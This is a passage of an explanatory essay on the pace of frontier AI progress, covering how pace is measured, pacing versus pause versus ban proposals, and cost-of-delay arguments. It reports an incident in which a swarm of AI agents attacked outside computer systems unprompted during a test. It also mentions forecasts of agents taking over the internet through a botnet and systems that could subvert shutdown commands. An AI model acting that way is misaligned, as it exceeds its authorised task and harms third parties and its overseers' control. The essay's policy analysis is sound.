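# Should frontier AI progress go faster, slower or stay at its present pace? Why the question is hard to answer

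## What "the pace of frontier AI" refers to

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and its pace is, loosely, the rate at which these systems improve. A few companies build them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry must slow down so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX agreed with him. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that each company already had enough reason to set a safe speed for itself, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia saw no need for new regulation, according to TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over 'AI doom' fears* (2026).

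People who answered "Faster or slower?" that autumn were often answering different questions. Altman wrote that pacing meant going slower than the industry otherwise could, not stopping, because safeguards are costly, as Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reported. Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow at all and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft addressed two speeds at once, calling for "deliberate pacing" and, in the same post, wider access to AI. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, focused on where progress should end. He wants a law that permanently bans AI "too powerful for humans to control", which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) contrasted with Amodei's milder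 plan.

### Raising capability and spreading it

Vertical scaling is raising the capability of the best systems, by whatever means: more computing power, better training methods, better data, more time to reason before answering. Horizontal deployment is spreading capability that already exists to more users, firms, countries and tasks. (In computing, vertical scaling means moving to a bigger server and horizontal scaling means adding more servers. Neither sense applies here.)

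Luisa Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, draws the same line without the labels. She says many people who hear "slow down AI" picture someone pulling the plug on ChatGPT. But the companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow, and everyone could go on using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do today. Businesses would keep finding uses for them and researchers would keep studying them. Vertical progress would stop while horizontal progress continued, perhaps for a long time, since she thinks society has barely begun to exploit the models it has. In a modest real case in November 2026, Anthropic moved its next model's pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) from November to January, which took nothing away from people already using Claude. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan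 to put 'speed limit' on AI* gives the delay as at least six weeks.

The opposite case is a model that a company trains but does not release, which advances the frontier without changing what the public can use. Anthropic came close to this too. Amodei said at the same time that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal deployment of one of them.

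Internal deployment, meaning use by the company's own staff, doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. It adds few users, but those users build the next model. If the current model does much of their work, internal deployment may speed up vertical progress more than a release to millions of people would. The two kinds of pace are defined separately because one can be fast while the other is slow. How strongly each affects the other is a separate question.

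People tend not to distinguish between them when they talk about speed. Rodriguez cites a figure that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, but it is impossible to tell from that figure alone what they want slowed. The journalist Jasmine Sun said on the podcast ChinaTalk that public anger about data centres and distrust of the companies had merged, over the late summer, with fear of rogue AI agents. Someone with any one of these concerns could tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast.

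### Speed, acceleration and three meanings of "unchanged"

The pace of frontier AI can mean its speed, which is how much the best systems improve in a year, or its acceleration, which is how much that yearly gain changes. Amodei's first complaint in September was about acceleration. He wrote that since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because AI systems had become better at building their successors, a feedback process called recursive self-improvement. OpenAI also reports a steep acceleration in 2026 on its own main measure, but attributes most of it to long-term research and spending on computing power, and only part to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Amodei and OpenAI agree more about the acceleration than about its cause, and how far the feedback will go is disputed.

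Growth in computing power could also slow even if every company wanted to go as fast as possible. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives two reasons to expect this in *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Each further jump in computing power costs far more than the last, and the returns are uncertain, so investors prefer to build one site, sell the product and see what it earns before deciding on the next. Bigger projects also take longer from start to finish.

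The default pace is the pace at which AI would progress if nobody acted to change it, and it need not be constant. "Leave the pace unchanged" can therefore mean at least three things: the same gain every year, the same growth rate every year, or no interference with the default pace, wherever it leads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best AI system can now complete tasks that take a skilled person 10 hours, up from 5 hours a year ago. The task length has grown by 5 hours, and it has also doubled. The three meanings then differ as follows.

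| Reading of "unchanged" | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same yearly gain (5 hours more each year) | 10 h | 15 h | 20 h | 25 h |
| Same growth rate (doubling each year) | 10 h | 20 h | 40 h | 80 h |
| No interference, and the default speeds up (×2.5, then ×3, then ×3.5) | 10 h | 25 h | 75 h | 263 h |
| No interference, and the default slows down (×1.75, then ×1.5, then ×1.25) | 10 h | 17.5 h | 26 h | 33 h |

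A rule that held progress to one doubling a year would seem like business as usual to someone who thinks in growth rates, but a drastic restraint to someone who compares it with an accelerating default. After three years, systems would be at less than a third of the level they could have reached. If the default were slowing, keeping the growth rate unchanged would take an active push. Amodei, who says progress under his plan "will still seem fast", and Altman, whose phrase is "slower than it otherwise could be", both measure slowness against an accelerating default. Under either description, next year's gain could still be bigger than last year's.

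A call for slower progress is clear only if it specifies how much slower, as well as the baseline. Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026) reported that Gene Munster, an investor who expects competition to prevent any real slowdown, compared the proposal to going from 200 miles an hour to 195. In the doubling row of the table, a cut of that proportion would delay the 80-hour system by about four weeks. Anthropic's postponed training run is instead a single delay of six weeks or more, after which progress can continue as fast as before. It delays the frontier as a whole only if no rival gets there first.

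Some measures limit acceleration more than speed. Anthropic has said that for the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at building later ones. If such models arrive every six months, the newest is out of the research for about 8 per cent of the time. If they arrive monthly, it is out for nearly half, so a fixed wait restricts research more as progress speeds up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) Amodei also proposed a similar law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, it would set an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for a much more capable model, with an exception for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. With a new model every six months, that would keep the newest one out of the research for a third to a half of the time. Progress would slow by less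 than that, because older models could still do the research in the meantime.

### Measuring capability

Any limit on the pace of frontier AI requires a way to measure that pace. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, argued on ChinaTalk that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred the idea of pacing to a pause. Four kinds of measurement are in use or have been proposed, and each fails in a different way.

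A capability index combines results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score. The usual method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so an old model and a new one can be placed on the same scale even if they never took the same test. But the scale has no natural unit. Ten extra points may reflect a small practical change at one end and an enormous one at the other, and "twice as capable" has no meaning on it. The choice of scale also affects whether the pace counts as unchanged. On a logarithmic scale, the doubling row of the table becomes a straight line, because a constant growth rate becomes a constant yearly gain.

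Task horizons are measured in human working time, which is easy to understand. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate changes with the time people needed. The model's horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50 per cent. The method depends on tasks long enough for the model to fail, but by 2026 the best models failed very few of METR's tasks. For such models the tests can establish only a minimum horizon, and a trend line through minimums is weak evidence of whether progress has sped up. Most employers would also want a success rate far above 50 per cent before they left a system unsupervised.

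Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, is easier to count because it leaves traces in chips, buildings and electricity. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the raw compute of a frontier training system grows about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. Cheaper chips account for part of that, but by the same estimate the cost of the systems still rises about 2.35-fold a year, which Epoch AI expects will eventually slow the growth. Compute is only an input, however, and developers can learn to do more with less of it. Rodriguez compares a limit on compute to a limit on a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. Her example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose model of early 2025 rivalled the best American ones with, reportedly, a fraction of the computing power. A METR staff member quoted in Mowshowitz's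 *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) says that gains in efficiency seem to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If that is right, a graph of compute would miss much of what the dispute is about.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another yardstick on 22 November 2026. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If p is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, the loss on that token is −log p, and the average loss over a long text is the log-perplexity:

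L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

A lower L is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero on fully predictable text. OpenAI computes L on internal code that it kept out of training, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematics problems that OpenAI had been giving its systems, and Pachocki expects further abilities, which he cannot name in advance, between 0.70 and 0.68. If L uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4's uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among about 2.5 equally likely tokens, compared with about 2.1 for the model at 0.76. This small drop in L came with a large gain in ability, and OpenAI did not foresee which abilities would appear at which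 values of L.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits that none of them will pass until they can monitor AI behaviour better. He concedes in his post that companies test on different data, that the score does not translate into performance on particular tasks, that the lowest achievable value is unknown, and that a model that reasons step by step before it answers becomes more capable with no change in its perplexity. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 117, the one that splits it into 130 tokens scores 0.90, while the one that splits it into 180 scores 0.65 and appears to have passed Pachocki's window. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix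 this problem, but differences in test data would remain.

Any measure of progress still needs a rule for deciding when progress has sped up. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) outline a procedure for automated AI research: choose a measure of progress, establish the baseline trend, and check whether a new model breaks it. They prefer this to estimating expected harm because automated research has no single route to harm. The result depends on which of the three readings of "unchanged" sets the baseline. Ordinary exponential growth will eventually register as a break from a baseline of equal yearly gains, but never from an exponential one.

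### Measuring adoption

Horizontal deployment has to be measured in other ways, such as surveys. Statistical offices and consultancies ask firms whether they use AI, and pollsters ask individuals. These surveys count adopters but reveal little about how extensively they use AI. A firm where one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot and a firm that has handed its customer service to AI agents may both tick "yes". Results also depend on whether the question covers any use or only regular use, and on whether the respondent knows how colleagues use AI. AI companies' records show how much people use a product, but each company has data only on its own customers.

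Firms' use of AI can deepen quickly even when the number of firms using it barely changes. Rodriguez reports OpenAI's statement that its AI agents now do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work, but a survey asking firms whether they use AI would record only a single "yes" for OpenAI.

The terms on which a company releases an AI model also matter. Anterola and colleagues include them in their model of misuse as a multiplier, s. Expected harm equals s times the harm expected if the AI model were open to any paying customer. So s is 1 for ordinary public access and below 1 when only vetted users have access. It can exceed 1 when a company publishes the AI model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because anyone can then copy it and remove its safeguards. Capability stays fixed while s varies, so the multiplier expresses the vertical and horizontal distinction algebraically.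 Their values for s are assumptions for illustration, and there is little evidence on how much the terms of release change real harm.

### Levels and levers

A level is the actor whose decision changes the pace, which can be a person, a company, an industry, a country or the world. A lever is what that actor acts on, such as chips, training compute, automated AI research, release or use. When Anthropic postponed a training run, the level was one company and the lever was training. Amodei's September plan began with single companies, then moved to the industry in democratic countries, and then to an agreement that would include authoritarian governments.

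When writers don't state the level they mean, they can hide a disagreement or create one. In his second essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads this as an objection to a pause by Anthropic or the United States while China continues. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties would be desirable, and suspects Amodei would still say no.

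## The case for slower progress

People who want slower progress share most of an argument but not a proposal, which is why the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had to ask Amodei whether he would welcome a pause that everyone joined. The argument is about vertical scaling, and it has four premises:

1. The capability of AI systems is outrunning people's means of understanding and controlling them.
2. The worst failures could never be undone.
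3. People could use extra time to make those failures less likely.
4. Slower progress would delay the benefits of AI, but they would still arrive.

If all four premises are true, a temporary delay reduces the chance of a permanent loss. Acting on the argument requires a fifth premise, that somebody can slow progress without giving the lead to a less careful developer.

### The premises and the people who deny them

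The evidence for the first premise comes largely from inside the companies. In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, more than 1,200 of their employees warned that AI might advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". One signatory, who works at Google DeepMind and goes by Xerxes, wrote in a comment that Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that developers can test whether a system behaves well, but can't yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. Amodei cites the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems during a test, though nobody had asked them to.

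Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, expects the gap to widen. Until recently, each new model required so much human work that there was time between releases to test the last one and fix what it could attack. Hammond expects that once AI systems do all of the research, each day will bring a gain that used to take three to six months. He also projected from past release dates that a new frontier model would come out roughly every day by January 2027, though he left open whether that pace makes sense. Anthropic's plan to begin pretraining its next model that month suggests a much slower pace.

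Mowshowitz thinks most sincere opponents of slowing down reject the first premise because they expect little further progress. He says the "fast" progress they defend is slower than what many signatories would accept. He is describing people he disagrees with, but if he is right, the two sides could want much the same speed and still disagree about the letter.

The second premise matters because people can learn from a failure that they survive. Amodei's most concrete forecast is that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, as badly behaved as OpenAI's, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The world could recover from that, but not from extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Estimates of those dangers vary enormously. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic and signed the letter, puts the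 chance of an outcome at least about as bad as extinction at around 40 per cent, and calls the number "very approximate vibes". Katja Grace (2022) reported in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that the median machine learning researcher in a survey gave a 5 to 10 per cent chance of AI destroying humanity. Dean Ball of OpenAI, another signatory, thinks that with even moderate prudence things will probably go extraordinarily well. His claim is that people can avoid extinction fairly easily if they try, not that it is reversible.

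Advocates support the third premise with lists of work to do. Amodei's includes better day-to-day operations at the companies, alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and longer testing, according to The Indian Express. Thomas would add experienced outside auditors, more automated alignment research and better defences against engineered disease. Altman said, more broadly, that society might need time to "harden" against new levels of capability, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

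Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), denies that work of this kind would be enough. In his clause-by-clause review of the letter, he questions whether security measures or oversight would help against machines that improve themselves beyond human ability. If they wouldn't, a year spent on them would achieve nothing, and Soares concludes that nobody should build such machines. But someone who expected the machines to be safe anyway could also deny that the year's work would make a difference, and conclude that there is no reason to wait.

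Thomas defends the fourth premise in passing, saying that little could do more than temporarily delay AI's potential. Grace finds it hard to see why a halt in AI research would last for ever. She also doubts that slower progress would mean giving up the near-term benefits, since wider use of existing techniques could already do a lot for medicine. People who expect to die before a delayed cure arrives have reason to disagree. Donald Trump rejects the premise. According to Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, he replied to Amodei that "whoever wins AI wins". On that view, a country that slows down loses the benefits to a rival.

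### Pacing, pausing and banning

Sanders told the companies in August that their own scientists had called for "a pause button", but the scientists had not asked for a pause. The Indian newspaper The Tribune ran a comment piece headlined *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving*, although Amodei had written that pacing does not mean halting. The proposals differ as follows.

| Proposal | What would happen | Who would act | When it would end |
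|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | Development of tools for slowing down, with no slowdown yet | US government, supporting an international effort | No slowdown to end |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Slower capability gains, with training continuing | Companies, then democratic governments, then others | No date; the aim is for safety work to keep up |
| Open letter, March 2023 | A pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI developers, or governments if they refused | After at least six months |
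| Sanders's letter, August 2026 | A pause in AI development | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | No date |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, announced September 2026 | A pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence | US government | Pause: once a new regulator has rules in place. Ban: never |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A worldwide ban on building superintelligence | Governments, by treaty | No date; not before someone can show that it is safe |

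"Pacing the Frontier" asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described these as tools to use if a slowdown ever became necessary. The modest wording let people with very different views sign. Ball wrote that he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be needed, and that any slowdown he had in mind would be temporary and would still leave progress much faster than today. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down". Their colleague Micah Carroll thought that an indefinite ban might become urgent.

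OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. According to a tally that Mowshowitz reprinted, based on LinkedIn headcounts, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff signed it, as did 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. In a copy that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier* on the day of publication, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate than other staff, so the letter is good evidence that people at the top of these companies are worried, but weak evidence of what ordinary employees think.

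Amodei went further in September by calling for slower gains now, through a three-step plan that starts with placing outside evaluators inside each company. A week earlier, the legislators behind three state AI safety laws had made a similar appeal, urging the companies to pace the frontier together in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Daniel Eth, an AI safety researcher, compares pausing to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to declining to bolt on a rocket that would take the car from 65 miles an hour to 10,000. Munster compared pacing to a car slowing from 200 to 195. Eth and Munster disagree about how fast AI would advance if nobody intervened.

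The 2023 open letter, which the Future of Life Institute organised and Musk signed, called for a pause of at least six months. The text that Longterm Wiki reproduces also says that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. They might well have lacked that confidence after six months. Sanders (2026) set no length for a pause. He wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg and held their companies to their own promises. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause if its safety procedures fell behind, and OpenAI and Meta had promised in 2025 to stop at a "critical" level of danger that they could not contain. He argued that AI had reached that level. If the promises are his standard, the pause would end when the safeguards were adequate, but he did not say who would judge that.

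His bill with Casar would make the end of the pause depend on a new federal agency. The pause would lift once the agency had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. An agency could do both without anyone having learned how to control the systems. The ban on superintelligence has no condition that would end it. It would cover systems that surpass human intelligence, that could overthrow governments or that can subvert commands to shut down, and individuals who broke it could go to prison for up to 20 years. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to want an outright ban. A permanent ban also gives up the fourth premise, because any benefits that only superintelligence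 could bring would be lost.

In October 2025, more than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reprints the text.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares call on governments to stop frontier AI development worldwide. Soares says that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or above 90 per cent, and that engineers who disagreed in this way about a bridge would close it at once. In two posts that Grace quotes, Yudkowsky explains why he thinks anything less than a worldwide ban would fail. If the careful companies held back, he wrote, a careless one would destroy the world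 perhaps a year later. He also wrote that within two years of the leader becoming able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well, unless hardware and software progress stopped everywhere. Amodei also thinks that one company's restraint achieves little, but he concludes that no company should stop alone.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say how to use the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about how AI goes wrong, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk. He therefore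 now accepts the third premise, which he previously denied.

A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* quotes his earlier essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he said that much stronger action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". He now, in effect, offers the Hugging Face incident and the acceleration since the summer as that evidence. The evidence is real but incomplete. He concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He predicts a catastrophe by assuming that capability will keep rising quickly while behaviour stays as bad as it was. Better alignment would make the second assumption false, and he wants the extra time to achieve it.

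This reasoning would seem to support a pause as well. If a year of slower progress is valuable, a year with no progress should be more so. In his November essay, Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits of AI are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he adds, "we would stop".

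Amodei's argument about authoritarian states has little force against a pause that China joined and both sides could verify. But the Indian Express reports that he thinks a full global pause is unlikely because compliance would be extremely difficult to check. He would rather see the United States widen its lead over the next three to five years and negotiate limits from that position. The size of AI's benefits is a weaker reason to prefer pacing to a pause, because pacing delays the benefits too. It favors pacing only if a pause would last much longer or be hard to end.

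Amodei's argument depends more on his belief that developers can build AI safely. He thinks that careful choices can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic can draw its rivals into a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's good practices to win staff and customers. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. He says that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to set an example, and so encourages others to join that race as well as to copy its practices. He believes that Anthropic's standards are still far too low for the example to justify the racing. Amodei admits that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field, and that a company in second place can also set an example, though a less powerful one.

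### Grace's reply to the charge of futility

Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, published her essay in December 2022. By her account, people worried about extinction from AI mostly dismissed the idea of actively slowing it at the time, and many thought that economic pressure makes technology unstoppable. She replies that people leave most possible technologies unbuilt and have held back several valuable ones, including human cloning, nuclear energy and genetically modified food. Biologists organised a moratorium on early work with recombinant DNA. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The vaccine ban supports her claim that societies can restrain technology, but it also shows that restraint can do harm.

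With the possible exception of weapons, none of her examples had as much money and military interest behind it as AI has now. But she claims only that progress responds to choices, and companies have since made some. Altman said the Hugging Face incident forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and Anthropic postponed a training run, both with rivals close behind.

Grace also questions whether AI development is an arms race. Suppose that two players each own goods worth 10 units and each decide whether to build powerful AI, which costs 1 unit. A player who builds alone takes everything the other has. In an ordinary arms race it then always pays to build, whatever the other does. Now add a probability p that building by anyone destroys everything both players own. Grace works out the case where p is 50 per cent. For any p, her assumptions give the following expected payoffs to the player choosing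 a row:

| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −1 − 10p | 9 − 20p |
| **Hold back** | −10 | 0 |

Building is always better if the risk is below 45 per cent and always worse if it is above 90 per cent. In between, it is better to build only if the rival builds. Grace stresses that the numbers are invented, and the lower threshold is sensitive to them. Setting the loss from destruction at 100 units, because extinction is far worse than losing a race, lowers that threshold to about 8 per cent, which is within the range her median researcher gave.

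The middle range is the important one for policy. Hammond describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by cheating even when it is sure the other will not. In Grace's middle range, a player who is confident that the other will hold back has no reason to cheat, so reliable information about what the rival is doing could be enough to prevent cheating. Verification tools like those the letter's signatories requested would then provide much of the enforcement. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, went further after the Hugging Face incident. He said that the companies were not in a prisoner's dilemma and that it was no longer rational for anyone at a frontier company to do capabilities research, even if others carried on. Mowshowitz was not ready to agree, but said he was less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

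In a second model, Grace lets each player divide its effort between safety and speed. She chose one case to look like an obvious reason to race. Unaligned AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, the rival spends nothing on safety, and a player who puts all its effort into safety has no chance of finishing first. The player still does best in the model by putting everything into safety, because half of that work also makes the rival's system safer. Grace says that the models "probably aren't very good" and that other plausible numbers would make speed the better choice. Even so, the models are evidence against assuming that racing is wise whenever a rival is racing.

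Another version of the objection is that slowing down might work but would only postpone the end by a couple of years. Grace answers that one year is eight billion person-years, during which governments and international relations change and the public can change its mind quickly, as it did in February 2020. A short delay might also lead to a longer one. She guessed, admitting she had little evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would produce a decent slowdown. By autumn 2026, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all backed Amodei's call. So far this has led to evaluators, short holds and a training run that moved by some weeks, which is less than Grace hoped for but more than the fatalists of 2022 expected.

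### The suspicion of commercial motive

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would favour Anthropic because only large, established companies could afford to comply. It adds that METR, a likely evaluator, takes money from a funder whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Amodei's sister. The Tribune's commentator welcomed the appeal to slow down but suspected it was meant to head off stricter laws, and objected to companies judging the risks of their own products. Romero notes that other readers saw the appeal as a marketing ploy before Anthropic's sale of shares on the stock market.

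Anyone who thinks Amodei's call was marketing has to explain why he took a risk with that sale. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reported that his call could lead the underwriters to cut the company's valuation or postpone the offering. The risk may have done him little harm, since Common Dreams reported that he was at the Nasdaq in November and the sale was still expected. He had also been asking for regulation since 2023, long before there were shares to promote, though The American Conservative treats that record as part of the same pattern.

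The cartel charge is stronger against some measures than others. Audits and paperwork burden small companies most. A limit on how fast the best systems may improve restricts the leaders first and gives everyone else time to catch up, so a company that wanted only to protect its lead would be foolish to propose it on its own. A limit that all the leaders shared would suit them better, because each could spend less without losing its position. Antitrust law exists to prevent that kind of agreement between competitors, and Hammond, who supports coordinated delays, wants narrow exemptions so that companies can, among other things, share safety practices and enforce the delays. Sanders, who doesn't sell AI, suspects the companies of the opposite, talking about caution while investing tens of billions of dollars in going faster.

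## The case for faster progress

Some people openly defend what Sanders suspects the companies of doing. They have four main arguments: delay costs lives, faster growth helps people alive now, powerful AI could prevent other catastrophes, and whoever leads in AI will shape what comes after. These rest on different premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the others. They also may not all justify deliberately speeding up progress, since an argument against delay may support only leaving the default pace alone.

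### The cost of delay in lives

About 60 million people die each year, most of them from diseases that become more common with age. Suppose that advanced AI would eventually let doctors prevent a share s of these deaths, and that slowing AI by one year makes the medical benefits arrive q years later. The number of lives lost to the delay is then roughly

60 million × s × q

This total does not depend on how quickly the benefits build up. Whether new treatments take five years to spread or thirty, a delay shifts the whole curve of lives saved per year, and the lives lost are the area between the old curve and the new one. The formula assumes that yearly deaths stay constant and that medicine would not have reached the same point without AI. If it would have, fewer lives are lost to the delay.

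| Share of deaths that AI would eventually prevent | Benefits arrive a full year later | Benefits arrive about five weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 6 million lives | 0.6 million lives |
| One third | 20 million lives | 2 million lives |
| Two thirds (roughly, an end to death from ageing) | 40 million lives | 4 million lives |

Sceptics reply that medicine is held back less by a lack of ideas than by the need for laboratory tests, years of trials and regulatory approval. But long trials don't by themselves make a delay in discovery less harmful. If trials take eight years, a drug that researchers discover a year later still reaches patients a year later. Limited capacity, however, does lower q. If hospitals can test 100 drugs a year and AI has already supplied 1,000 candidates, a year without new candidates would delay new treatments very little, because the hospitals have a backlog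 to work through. The Trump administration accepted part of this objection in its July 2025 plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). It wrote that AI's predictions are of little use unless scientists can also run more experiments, and it proposed automated laboratories for that purpose.

Advocates of slower progress have another reply, that a delay only postpones the benefits while extinction is permanent. That is true for humanity as a whole, but death is also permanent for anyone who dies during the delay. The two losses can be compared by counting deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. In the bottom row of the table, a year's delay would have to cut the risk by half a point to save as many people as it cost. In the top row, less than a tenth of a point would be enough. (Nick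 Bostrom, a philosopher, has a model of when to launch superintelligence that counts years of life instead.)

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate jobs, reasons in this way. He would clearly accept a year's delay if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay for one point. He says that during a decade's delay, nearly a billion people would die whom faster medical progress might have saved. That figure is too high, because only about 600 million people die from all causes in a decade at the present rate, although the number will rise as populations age. Barnett's conclusion still holds if AI could prevent two thirds of those 600 million deaths, since 400 million people would die because of the delay, while the lower extinction risk would save an expected 80 million lives. If AI could prevent only a tenth, 60 million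 would die because of the delay, and it would be worth it.

### What existing systems could do for medicine

How much AI could do for medicine depends on which AI is used. Many people die of conditions that doctors already know how to treat, because nobody diagnosed them in time or because they couldn't get care. Existing models could help with diagnosis, paperwork and advice to patients, though poor countries are often short of staff, drugs and money, which software can only partly relieve. Saving these people mostly requires horizontal deployment, meaning wider use of existing models. The administration wrote in its plan that the bottleneck was not necessarily a lack of models or tools but slow adoption, especially in large organisations. It singled out healthcare, where it blamed distrust, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards. Models have improved a great deal since 2025,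 so they probably have more unused potential now.

It is harder to tell which kind of AI progress would produce new treatments. A reader of Barnett's suggested speeding up specialised scientific tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, while slowing the general-purpose language models that cause most of the worry. Barnett disagreed, because he expects AlphaFold to matter much less for health than general-purpose agents. He argued that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, because the scanners depended on other industries, including large-scale helium liquefaction. For similar reasons, he doubts that better medical AI alone would cure cancer or reverse ageing. He thinks the agents are risky because they are so generally useful, and that developers can't remove the danger without making them less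 useful.

The MRI example also supports the sceptics' case. If the lack of a helium industry could hold back a scanner, a lack of factories could hold back a cure for ageing, however capable the AI that designed it. The agents would also have to speed up factory construction. Barnett expects them to transform the wider economy, so his medical forecast depends on a much larger economic one.

Nobody has measured how many of the preventable deaths existing AI systems could prevent and how many would require systems not yet built. A reasonable guess is that existing models could address a good part of the table's top row if hospitals used them well, and that the bottom row would require much more capable models. If so, slowing vertical scaling while hospitals continue to adopt AI would sacrifice little of the near-term benefit but delay the larger, more speculative one, which accounts for most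 of the lives in Barnett's calculation.

### Growth, and Barnett's case for looking at the near term

Faster economic growth would bring benefits beyond medicine. Suppose incomes grow by 2 per cent a year without advanced AI and by 5 per cent with it. A year's delay would then leave incomes about 3 per cent lower at every later date than they would have been without the delay. In a world economy of over $100 trillion, that is more than $3 trillion a year. The loss seems smaller when measured in time, because people would reach each later level of income about seven months late. If AI raised growth to 30 per cent, incomes would be more than a fifth lower and people would reach each level about 11 months late. Except where poverty kills, growth is a weaker reason to hurry than saving lives, because most people could make up for such a wait, while death is irreversible.

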